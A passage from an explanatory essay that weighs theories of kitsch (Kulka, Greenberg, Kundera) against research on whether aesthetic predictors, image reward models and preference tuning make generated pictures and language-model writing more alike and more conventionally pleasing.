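| Macdonald: producers and public shape each other's taste | Raters come to prefer whatever resembles earlier generated work, including tasteful imitations of art. | People new to generated work make the same choices as people who see it every day. |
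| Kulka: kitsch is recognised at once and adds nothing | Vague prompts produce more charming subjects that anyone can name. The pictures add little to what the prompt already brings to mind. | The subjects stay the same, or tuned pictures add more than untuned ones. |
| Broch, Kundera and Scruton: kitsch is false feeling | Unpleasant details disappear even when people ask for them, and replies become more flattering. | The requested details survive, and replies are no more flattering than before. |
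| Solomon and Küpper: easy tenderness is harmless | People get tenderness when they want it and are still content with it later. | Tenderness turns up where nobody asked for it, or people regret having liked it. |
| Bourdieu: taste follows schooling | Raters with an art education reward different pictures, so tuning on their choices leads to a different house style. | Trained and untrained raters reward the same pictures. |

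## Do image scores favour kitsch, and do the generators converge on it?

Preference tuning will push a generator towards kitsch only if kitsch gets high scores. The obvious test would be to score paintings that critics have called kitsch alongside admired paintings of the same subjects. Researchers have instead scored large collections of art and photographs, which gives a fairly good idea of which kinds of image score highly.

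### Street scenes, Picassos and Hokusai

Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which had helped select the training pictures for early versions of Stable Diffusion, on 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. Most of these works are Western art made between about 1850 and 1950. The predictor scores pictures out of 10, and the researchers counted the works that scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality.

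Edouard Cortès painted wet Paris boulevards at dusk, with glowing lamps and shop windows, and Antoine Blanchard painted very similar scenes. Nearly all of each painter's work passed.

| WikiArt group (groups overlap) | Works | Scoring 6.5 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 168 | 99% |
| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 208 | 97% |
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 539 | 12% |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 693 | 5% |
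| Landscapes | 13,358 | 505 | 4% |
| Illustrations | 1,902 | 11 | 0.6% |
| Cubist works | 2,235 | 12 | 0.5% |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 | 0% |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 | 0% |

A glowing boulevard meets Kulka's first two conditions, since most people find it charming and everyone can see what it is. The predictor also ranks realistic painting above Cubism, as Greenberg's peasant did. The two street painters account for most of the cityscapes' lead. If WikiArt files all their pictures as cityscapes, only about 4 per cent of the other painters' cityscapes score 6.5 or more, which is no higher than the share for landscapes.

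Other rows fit less well. Greenberg's favourite examples of kitsch included magazine covers, but illustrations do about as badly as Cubism. Dalí painted recognisable things with great precision, and none of his works passed. Kulka could answer that Dalí's combinations of things do change what people associate with them, so his works ought to do badly on a score that favours kitsch. But they would also do badly on a score that favours pictures resembling photographs. Taylor and colleagues think "photorealism" is a better description than "aesthetics" of what the predictor measures.

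Subject matter also seems to affect the scores. Among 27 randomly chosen pictures that scored 6.5 or more, the researchers found 11 of landscapes or nature, 9 of cities and 7 of people. Half of the 40 pictures they examined that scored below 5.5 showed inanimate objects. A museum's photograph of a pot is as realistic as a photograph can be, so realism alone doesn't explain the scores.

The best evidence against treating a high score as a sign of kitsch comes from the collection of the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from it, and only 177 reached 6.5. Hokusai made 32 of those, more than any other artist, and Hiroshige, another Japanese printmaker, made 23. Greenberg had named Hokusai as an artist whom cultivated people of different periods and countries admire. Hokusai's prints are not photorealistic either, since they use outlines and flat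 areas of colour.

The predictor therefore gives high scores to some easily enjoyed pictures that critics admire and some that they don't. This fits Carroll's view, that being easy to enjoy is not a defect, better than it fits Greenberg's.

### Whose marks they were

Kitsch is supposed to please almost everyone, but the marks used to train the predictor came from rather unusual groups of people. Christoph Schuhmann, the German schoolteacher who founded the non-profit LAION, built the predictor on his own. It is a small network that uses a picture's CLIP embedding to predict the mark people would give the picture.

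About 60 per cent of the pictures Schuhmann trained the predictor on were photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language site where photographers enter themed contests and vote on each other's work. Each photograph had roughly 210 votes. Another third were early AI-generated images, most of which had only one rating, and 50 enthusiasts supplied 87 per cent of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining images, which he added to help the predictor judge pictures containing text. He combined the three sets according to what he called his "subjective taste".

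The predictor therefore reflects the tastes of photography enthusiasts and some AI hobbyists more than those of the general public. Komar and Melamid had a better claim to know what most people want, because they hired market researchers.

The contests introduced a further bias. Voters on DPChallenge judged how good a photograph was for its theme, and photographs in contests on themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. Schuhmann trained his predictor on the marks without the themes. It could therefore score a good photograph of something frightening below a mediocre photograph of the sky, even though the two had never been in the same contest.

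Averaging votes hides disagreement, just as pooling choices does. The researchers who collected the DPChallenge photographs found that the ones that divided voters tended to be unconventional, for example because the photographer had used a technique in a new way. They kept the full spread of votes for each photograph, but the predictor learned only the average.

### Asking for blur and clashing colours

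Unlike aesthetic predictors, reward models usually take the prompt as input. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps when a user asks for something that most people would rate poorly.

They started with 300 captions of everyday photographs. For each caption, they picked two to four faults, such as poor lighting or clashing colours, from a guide for people who rate images. A language model then rewrote the caption to describe a picture with those faults. The rewritten captions included a heavily blurred skier and a fire hydrant in the dark with warped shapes. Each of ten generators then made one picture from each original caption and another from the rewritten one.

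Each scoring model received the rewritten prompt and both pictures, and should have given the higher score to the picture that matched the prompt better. The researchers used a large vision-language model to identify that picture, and its choices agreed closely with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). They left out ties.

| Scoring model | Trained on people's preferences? | Picked the better match |
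|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 97% |
| CLIP | No | 91% |
| GPT-5 Chat | General-purpose chatbot | 85% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85% |
| HPS | Yes | 84% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76% |
| MPS | Yes | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 57% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38% |

HPSv3 did worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Developers built several of these reward models on BLIP or CLIP, which only estimate how well a picture fits a text. These base models did well on the prompts before any training on preferences, so the prompts can't have been too hard to understand.

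Training on preferences did not always reduce agreement with the judge by much. PickScore agreed with the judge as often as GPT-5 Chat did, and came only six points behind CLIP. But the three HPS models did worse with each version.

Guo and colleagues blame how HPSv3's developers selected judgements. Raters qualified only if they agreed with professional artists 80 per cent of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95 per cent. Both rules remove disagreement, which is where a taste for blur would show up. This explanation is plausible, but the three versions differ in other ways, and nobody has retrained HPSv3 with the disputed pairs included.

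The test shows that some reward models give so much weight to general attractiveness that it can outweigh an explicit request. This is not yet evidence of kitsch, because a sharp picture of a skier is no more sentimental than a blurred one.

The generators varied just as much. Guo and colleagues measured how far a picture's HPSv3 score, judged against the original caption, fell when the prompt asked for faults. A large fall means the generator gave up conventional good looks. Scores for FLUX.1 Dev, a popular open-weight generator, fell by 3.2 points. Scores for DanceFlux, a version of it tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores, fell by only 1.1. For about 64 per cent of the prompts, the picture DanceFlux made when asked for faults fitted that request no better than its ordinary picture did.

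Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore cut the fall from 5.2 points to 2.8. The tuned version's pictures were more polished but still matched the requests about as often as the original's. Playground 2.5, a version of the SDXL generator tuned for looks, fell slightly further than SDXL itself, probably because SDXL's ordinary pictures already scored lower.

The score for Google's Nano Banana fell by 9.4 points, far more than any other generator's. Its ordinary pictures scored about 12.1, almost the same as FLUX.1 Dev's, so it made conventionally attractive pictures by default and unattractive ones on request. Guo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-Image can also do both. Neither company publishes enough about its training for outsiders to tell whether it used less preference tuning or a better kind. The results show that a generator can have both abilities, and they suggest that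 DanceFlux is a poor guide to what people get from a leading commercial product.

### Paintings and unhappy faces

Generated pictures of blurred skiers might be bad in ways unrelated to the prompt, so Guo and colleagues also used 2,928 real photographs whose blur, grain or odd exposure looked deliberate. They generated a clean picture of the same content for each photograph, then used HPSv3 to score both against a prompt that described the photographer's style. The clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. When the style imitated damaged or ageing film, the gap was 13.2 points.

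HPSv3 also gives paintings low scores. About 10,000 of them averaged 5.9, which would have put painters tenth out of twelve in an August 2025 ranking of image generators. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.2, while polished generated images typically score between 10 and 15. On a conference poster, Guo and colleagues also report a score of 1.7 for Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*.

The poster also shows a painted landscape that scored −4.3 and a still life that scored −3.2, which suggests that HPSv3 does not simply favour kitsch over art. Landscapes are among the subjects that people like most, so this one should have scored higher if HPSv3 favoured charming, recognisable subjects as such. The model seems to respond more to finish, meaning sharp detail, clean surfaces and good lighting. Kulka's definition doesn't mention finish, so a crudely made garden gnome can still be kitsch, and gloss alone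 doesn't make a picture of a chair kitsch.

The emotion test is closer to what critics of kitsch have complained about. Guo and colleagues used Nano Banana to generate pictures of happy people, then edited each one to make the person look sad, angry or frightened while trying to keep everything else the same. A reward model given a prompt that described the unhappy emotion should have scored the edited picture higher than the original.

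| Scoring model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (not trained on preferences) | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 scored the happy one higher 81 per cent of the time. But all three reward models did best on sadness. In the poster's example, the happy face scores 14.6, the sad one 12.8, the angry one 11.4 and the frightened one 10.6. Kulka advised his painter that the child should cry quietly. A score that penalises sadness less than anger or fear would push a generator in that direction. The evidence is slight, though, and ImageReward and HPSv2 are much less biased than HPSv3.

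The researchers then looked for the same bias in the generators. They wrote 30 neutral prompts with a blank for an emotion, filled each blank with four emotions in turn, and used BLIP to score how clearly the resulting face showed the requested emotion. The tuning that turned FLUX.1 Dev into DanceFlux raised the score for happiness from 0.50 to 0.61, but lowered it for anger from 0.51 to 0.27 and for sadness from 0.48 to 0.36. Two other models scored higher on both negative emotions. Nano Banana got 0.84 for anger and 0.70 for sadness, and FLUX.1 Krea, a version of FLUX that one team tuned to its own taste, got 0.65 and 0.55.

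DanceFlux treated political subjects similarly. Guo and colleagues gave it and FLUX.1 Krea the same prompts about war, pollution, censorship and inequality. By their account, Krea kept the criticism and DanceFlux turned it into something polished. HPSv3 gave DanceFlux's picture the higher score in all 20 pairs. This fits Kundera's remark that kitsch excludes whatever people find unacceptable, but the researchers themselves judged which pictures had lost their point.

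### How tuning narrows the output

A generator that makes everyone cheerful could still make them cheerful in many different ways. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether tuning also makes the outputs more alike. It defines preference mode collapse as a generator settling on a narrow range of outputs that score well.

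They trace the problem to a bias in the reward model, HPSv2.1, which gives high scores to smooth, glossy images even when they don't suit the prompt. In one example, the generator produced an oily, overworked image for a prompt that asked for minimalism, and the reward model scored it highly but a person did not. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt for a glossy image lowers its score, which suggests that the gloss had been raising the score.

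Training then magnifies this leaning. In the competition between groups of pictures that Liu and colleagues describe in *DiverseGRPO*, a small lead in score can be enough for one group to take over. Suppose glossy pictures start as 10 per cent of the output and score slightly more than everything else. They take as long to grow from 10 to 50 per cent as from 50 to 90, and as long again to reach nearly 99. If their lead in score were half as large, each stage would take twice as long.

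Composition is especially vulnerable because of the way image generators work. They turn noise into a picture in a series of steps, and the early steps settle the layout while the later ones fill in detail. Liu and colleagues let pictures share some of their steps and measured how alike they became. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66 per cent of the change in diversity. But the standard penalty for drifting from the starting model is divided by the amount of randomness at each step. Randomness is greatest at the beginning, so the penalty is weakest when the generator sets the layout and strongest when it adds detail.

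Rare pictures may then disappear before training can make them more common. Liu and colleagues show an elephant seen from the side that appeared at step 720 of a training run. Their method gives unusual pictures a bonus, so side views kept appearing. In ordinary training, a side view gets only its own score, with no bonus for differing from the other elephants.

Chen and colleagues measured the damage with 3,200 prompts that ask for variety by naming different kinds of faces, 27 styles of painting, different numbers of objects and different tones, such as dim light or muted colour. The table shows results for FLUX.1 Dev before and after four kinds of tuning on HPSv2.1.

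| Version | Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Coverage of art styles | Variety of layout | Variety of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this tuning | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| SRPO | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| D²-Align (the remedy) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Coverage of styles measures the range of WikiArt paintings that the outputs most resemble, relative to the range for a sample of real paintings. Flow-GRPO cut it by three quarters, so users got something closer to a single house style whether they asked for Rococo or Cubism. SRPO, however, increased coverage, so tuning on a reward model's scores doesn't necessarily narrow a generator's range. Adding CLIP's score to the reward raised Flow-GRPO's coverage from 0.04 to 0.13 and left its faces as varied as they were before tuning.

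D²-Align corrects the score before tuning the generator on it. HPSv2.1 scores a picture by comparing its embedding with the prompt's. Chen and colleagues learn a fixed adjustment to the prompt's embedding that offsets the reward model's bias, much as adding "realistic" did. The learned adjustment worked better than words they had picked by hand.

The figures are impressive, but the comparison may overstate the remedy's benefit. Chen and colleagues tuned the generator for 20 steps with D²-Align and SRPO, the two methods that kept the variety, and for 300 with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because a step of one method can change a generator more than a step of another, but some of the benefit may still come from tuning less.

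*DiverseGRPO* combines its bonus for unusual pictures with a stronger penalty on drift in the first few steps and none later. Liu and colleagues measured the perceptual distance between pairs of outputs, where a higher figure means more variety:

| Generator and reward model | Tuned without the remedy | Tuned with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 |
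| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 |

These are gains of 14 to 19 per cent, with no loss on the measures of quality. But the figures in the middle column come from generators that Liu and colleagues had already tuned, and they had left out the penalty for drift because it slowed the improvement in scores. The gains therefore don't show how much variety the tuning had removed, or how much of it the remedy restored.

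Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also produced less varied images after tuning on PickScore than on HPSv3, even though PickScore had been the best of the reward models at respecting unusual requests and HPSv3 the worst. Judging requests fairly and keeping outputs varied seem to be separate problems, although the two training runs may have differed in other ways.

It is unclear whether people like what the generators converge on. Chen and colleagues showed 20 people pictures from all five versions of FLUX.1 Dev for each of 100 prompts and asked which they preferred overall. They chose the D²-Align version's picture 48 per cent of the time, though the Flow-GRPO version had the highest HPSv2.1 scores. Flow-GRPO had also reduced the generator's score on a separate aesthetic predictor, from 6.4 to 5.9. Kitsch has to appeal widely and immediately. To the extent that heavy tuning produces a gloss that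 only the reward model scores highly, the pictures lack that appeal and are not kitsch.

### Lighthouses and palaces

The tests so far used prompts that specify a subject, so they can't show which subjects a generator drifts towards when the prompt leaves the subject open. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) comes closer to testing this. SDXL made a picture from a prompt, a second model called LLaVA described the picture, and the description became SDXL's next prompt. This repeated for 100 rounds. One starting prompt, quoted in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025), was about someone alone in nature who finds an eight-page book in a forgotten language.

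All 700 runs drifted towards the same few kinds of picture. The researchers counted 12 dominant motifs, among them stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors, and called them "visual elevator music".

Both motifs would suit Kulka's painter. A lighthouse in a storm is dramatic and easy to recognise. Palatial interiors are less touching, but Ryynänen's point about kitsch and fake luxury applies to them.

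These loops can't show that preference tuning is responsible, because Hintze and colleagues did not compare the same generator before and after tuning. SDXL was also the less heavily tuned of the two related generators in Guo and colleagues' test. LLaVA could be equally responsible. If its description leaves out what is odd about a picture, SDXL has to fill the gap with something ordinary, and a hundred rounds of this would erase almost any idea. Hintze and colleagues compare the process to the way shared biases grow stronger when people pass something on to one another.

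Hintze suspects that the convergence comes mainly from the training pictures. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, he says that what the models' training images have in common "is what we take pictures of". The same convergence appeared with four generators and four describers, and when the researchers added more randomness. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, a settled picture sometimes switched suddenly to another stock motif after several hundred rounds.

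If Hintze is right, the lighthouses come from the base probabilities in the tuning formula, so preference tuning might strengthen the tendency to produce them but did not create it. To measure how much tuning adds, researchers could run the loop with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and again with the version tuned on PickScore, using the same describer.

### Greenberg's and Kulka's predictions so far

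Greenberg expected style to vary more than subject and mood. The evidence on mood supports him for at least one heavily tuned generator, DanceFlux, which turned requests for anger and sadness into something milder. But his claim about style fails for Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which narrowed FLUX.1 Dev's range of styles even when the prompt named a style.

He could fairly reply that he was describing an industry, which borrows a new "twist" when the public tires of the old one, whereas a single generator doesn't borrow new twists once its training is over. The right comparison would be across several years of releases, to see whether the default look keeps changing while the subjects and moods stay the same. None of these researchers timed viewers, so their studies don't test his prediction that people will take in tuned pictures faster.

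Kulka's prediction about subjects has some indirect support. The LAION predictor scores landscapes, cities and people highly, and the loops end in scenes that almost anyone would recognise and many would find appealing. But neither result shows an effect of preference tuning, because the predictor's scores affect which pictures a generator learns from, and the loops were not compared with an untuned model. His third condition, that the picture adds little to what people already associate with the subject, remains untested.

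Researchers could test most of this with generators that already exist. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has a version tuned on PickScore and another tuned on GenEval, which rewards following the prompt accurately, regardless of how the picture looks. The original model and both tuned versions could each make many pictures from a vague prompt such as "a picture for my wall". People who hadn't seen the prompt would name each picture's subject as quickly as they could and say how pleasant they found it. Others would list what the prompt and the pictures bring to mind.

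Kulka would expect the PickScore version to produce more charming subjects and fewer new associations, and Greenberg would expect people to name its subjects faster. If the GenEval version changed just as much, the cause would mostly be tuning itself rather than people's preferences.

The scores need a separate test that holds the subject constant. Camille Pissarro also painted Paris boulevards, some of them in the rain, and critics rate his far above Cortès's. If the LAION predictor scored the two painters' boulevards about equally, it would be responding to the subject. If it scored Cortès's much higher, it would be responding to something in the way he painted them, and critics could then argue about whether that is what they mean by kitsch.

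## Does preference training make writing more alike?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 language models. The largest group compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The river metaphor is instantly recognisable and adds little to what people already associate with time, so it meets two of Kulka's three conditions for kitsch.

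But poets compared time to a river long before chatbots existed, so the models could have learned the metaphor from ordinary text. To attribute it to preference tuning, researchers would have to show that the tuning makes the metaphor more common than it was in the base model, and that the other stages of training don't do the same.

### How alike the answers are

Jiang and colleagues tested the models on 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the researchers averaged the embedding similarity across all pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. A sampling method designed to increase variety lowered that share only to 61 per cent.

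For comparison, answers picked at random from the whole collection had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. This comparison may make the models look worse than they are, because two answers to the same request share a subject. Two people describing the same phone case would also write fairly similar things. Jiang and colleagues say the random pairs only show what the scale means. They did not measure how similar people's answers to these requests would be.

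Different models also gave similar answers, which is more surprising. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average, so someone who switched chatbots for a fresh idea would often not have found one. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones might behave differently.

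Models from different companies may converge because the companies' raters like the same things, or because the models learned from the same web pages or from each other's output. Jiang and colleagues do not determine the cause, and they did not compare the tuned models with the base models they were built from.

### Scores for answers that divide people

The same researchers collected unusually many opinions about each answer. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people choose between the two answers in each of 500 pairs. People often disagreed, as one would expect for poems and mottoes. The researchers compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scores followed people's ratings less closely for answers that people disagreed about, and also among answers that people liked about equally.

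Suppose people like two poems equally, but the reward model scores one slightly higher. If the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak, that small difference can lead the tuned model to produce the higher-scoring poem almost every time. Sameness could then come from errors in the reward model rather than from anyone's taste.

However, some of the drop in correlation would occur even with an excellent reward model, because when answers have nearly equal average ratings, the remaining differences are largely chance. A more informative test would measure how much a reward model's scores differ between equally popular answers, and whether several reward models score the same ones higher.

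### A preference for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that training on human preferences would narrow a model's writing even if the reward model were perfect. They blame typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good outputs. They attribute this bias partly to familiar text being easier to process, and Ortlieb and Carbon think the same ease contributes to the appeal of kitsch.

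To measure how conventional a text is, Zhang and colleagues use the probability that a base model assigns to it, since the base model learned from a huge amount of ordinary writing. They assume that raters' scores have two parts, apart from noise:

score = true quality + α × log(base probability)

Here α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. The formula for the optimum multiplies an output's base probability by exp(score / β). The familiarity part of the score contributes exp(α × log(base probability) / β), which is the base probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the base probability itself adds 1 to the power, so that

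new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

The bias raises the exponent above 1, so tuning makes the most common of several equally good outputs even more common relative to the others. Without the bias, α is zero and tuning leaves their ratios unchanged.

Suppose a base model can produce three equally funny jokes about coffee. In one, the coffee gets mugged; in another, sad coffee is called "depresso"; and in the third, cold brew is coffee that took a gap year. The table shows how often the model would produce each joke after tuning if it started with the probabilities in the top row.

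| α/β | Exponent | Mugged | Depresso | Gap year | Effective number of jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 98% | 1.5% | 0.002% | 1.1 |

The mugging joke starts out twice as common as the depresso joke. An exponent of 2 makes it four times as common, and an exponent of 6 makes it 64 times as common, even if nobody finds it funnier than the other two jokes.

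To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot responses that people had rated for correctness, helpfulness and other qualities. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A lead of one standard deviation in typicality gave a response about a 59 per cent chance of being rated more helpful. In four other collections of preferences, one of them judged by GPT-4 instead of people, the preferred response was the more typical one in roughly 52 to 62 per cent of pairs.

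These estimates can't be used directly in the exponent. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word), but the derivation uses the log probability of the whole response. If two responses are 100 tokens long, the difference between their averages is a hundredth of the difference between their totals, so the right α for the whole response is about 0.006, not 0.57. The exponent would then be only 1.06 with β at 0.1, but 6.7 with β at the common setting of 0.001. The bias can therefore have a large effect on long responses, but only when the penalty on drift is very weak.

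It is also unclear how much of the effect is a bias. Two responses can be equally correct while one is better organised or easier to follow, and a base model may well assign that one a higher probability. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ran into this problem when they tried to produce stories that were less predictable but just as good. They raised the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. One of the resulting stories includes a map that shows a river, then a statement that the river has not existed for centuries, and then a question about how it can be missing from the map.

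The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing how each story was produced, and judged the more predictable one better in six pairs. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. The sample is tiny, and the researchers had chosen four of the pairs as extreme cases. Still, raters who prefer predictable writing may do so partly because it makes more sense. To separate the two preferences, researchers would need pairs matched for coherence as well as correctness.

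### Asking for five jokes at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy called verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In their account, a narrowed model responds to a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but responds to a request for several with a typical set of jokes, which is varied.

Verbalized sampling works well in the paper's examples. When asked several times for a story about a bear, a model kept writing about an old bear ambling through a forest. With this method, one bear came out of hibernation into a maze of glass trees, and another worked as a tax accountant in Seattle.

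They measured the effect on poems with Tulu 3, an open family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Diversity, defined as 100 per cent minus the average similarity, was 45.4 per cent for the base model, 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after direct preference optimization (DPO). The model after DPO therefore had 24 per cent of the base model's diversity when asked for one poem at a time. With verbalized sampling, it had 67 per cent.

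So the tuned model could still write varied poems, but this is little evidence of why it didn't do so when asked for one at a time. Asking for several at once should work in much the same way whether preferences, fine-tuning or something else caused the narrowing.

The probabilities may not add much either. People rated how different pairs of jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 1.83 for jokes requested one at a time, 2.93 for jokes from a plain list of five and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. The difference between the plain list and verbalized sampling was larger for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers in a list, or slightly worse.

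Nik Khah and Bahreini tried a related instruction on Zephyr, a small open model, asking it for a story to which it would assign a probability below 10 per cent. The stories were no less predictable than usual. They were full of apocalypses, last calls and hidden rooms, which suggests that the model associated unlikely stories with melodrama. Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models benefit more from their method, so a stronger model might have done better.

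The Tulu results also count against the claim that preferences are the main cause. Supervised fine-tuning removed more than twice as many percentage points of diversity as DPO did, although DPO then halved what was left.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues examined the training stages of Olmo 3 in more detail. Its "Think" line reasons before answering, while its "Instruct" line answers directly. Training for both ends with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The table shows how much of the base model's content diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks that include summaries, maths and code as well as stories.

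| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Last round | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Preference tuning appears to have removed little variety in the Think line, but it could only remove what fine-tuning had left. In the Instruct line, DPO removed more than a third of the remaining variety, and it might have done the same in the Think line if fine-tuning had left more.

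Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model either. The developers fine-tuned the Think line on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. They then built the Instruct line by training that fine-tuned version on examples from a wider range of sources, and its diversity rose from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's. The 38 per cent loss shown for Instruct in the table is what remained after this partial recovery. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of examples largely determines when variety disappears, although both lines end up with about the same amount.

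These percentages still don't show how much of the narrowing people's preferences caused. The models that wrote the fine-tuning examples had themselves been trained partly on preferences, and Olmo 3 may have inherited some of their sameness by imitating them. The DPO stage is weak evidence about the effect of human raters, because it used few if any direct human choices. Many of its pairs came from Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's and treats the stronger model's as preferred. In the Instruct line, a GPT model judged other pairs.

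The results for stories are more extreme than the averages. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 stories per prompt and used GPT-4.1 mini to compare each version's stories with the base model's.

| Version | Effective number of distinct stories | Preferred to the base model's |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.9 | – |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, finished | 2.6 | 97.3% |
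| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, finished | 2.6 | 97.3% |

Most of the improvement in quality and most of the loss of variety came with fine-tuning. DPO added a little to both. Someone who asks the finished model for a single story gets a much better one but can't notice the loss of variety, which appears only when many people ask for stories or one person asks repeatedly.

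Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. These kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always narrow a model's writing, at least when the reward is unrelated to writing.

### Predictable writers and their judges

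A win rate of 97 per cent would be less impressive if the judge were biased towards familiar writing. GPT-4.1 mini is itself a tuned model, so the training that made other models predictable might have led it to rate predictable stories more highly.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this idea on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had each version write 20 stories for each of ten prompts. They then measured how surprising the stories were, meaning how low a probability the other family's base model gave, on average, to each next token. Compared with the base model's stories, OLMo-2's were 9.2 per cent less surprising after supervised fine-tuning and 7.0 per cent less surprising after DPO. For Zephyr the figures were 24.9 and 24.0 per cent.

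Preference tuning made the stories very slightly less predictable to an outside model, whereas the typicality account suggests they should have become even more predictable. Within each family, however, the DPO stories were more predictable to the finished model than the fine-tuned ones were. DPO may have strengthened each family's own style without making the stories more ordinary in general.

The researchers next used every version as a judge and found that training had changed the models' judgments far less than their writing. Each version compared 200 pairs of stories by the other model family and gave a probability that one was better. By the best estimates, no trained model favored the more predictable story by even one percentage point more than its base model did. The data don't rule out an increase of about five points on pairs that differed widely in predictability.

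This is somewhat reassuring about model judges, but GPT-4.1 mini was not among those tested. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite earlier work in which model judges favoured easily predicted text more than people did. In their own study, they paired stories from different stages, so a preference for predictable stories could have cancelled out a dislike of something else about the later stages.

They also found that, after fine-tuning, Zephyr chose a scrambled version of a story over the original 87 per cent of the time when asked which was "more creative", but chose the original 88 per cent of the time when asked which was "better". Anyone who uses a small model to score creativity should check that it can tell a story from scrambled text.

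### New words for the same story

Olmo 3's stories grew more varied in wording as their content converged, which recalls Greenberg's remark that kitsch changes in style but always stays the same. Most of the rise in wording variety came with the Think line's fine-tuning, which raised the measure from 0.23 to 0.73. DPO then raised it to 0.83. Some of the rise may reflect less repetition, because base models often repeat themselves and that would lower their score.

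In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" produced three in which a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. In one, there is a lipstick stain on her coffee mug. In another, she has left a book with a bookmark between pages 107 and 108. Adorno and Horkheimer had complained that films, too, followed a fixed plan with interchangeable details.

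The stories fit Greenberg's claim less well. He meant changes of style, such as borrowing from Cubism one year and from another movement the next, whereas the three Elara stories use different words but have the same hushed, wistful tone. The equivalent here would be telling Elara's disappearance as a police report and then as a fairy tale. To test his claim, researchers could ask readers to sort a model's stories by style and then by plot, and see which sorting produced more groups.

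### More alike than people?

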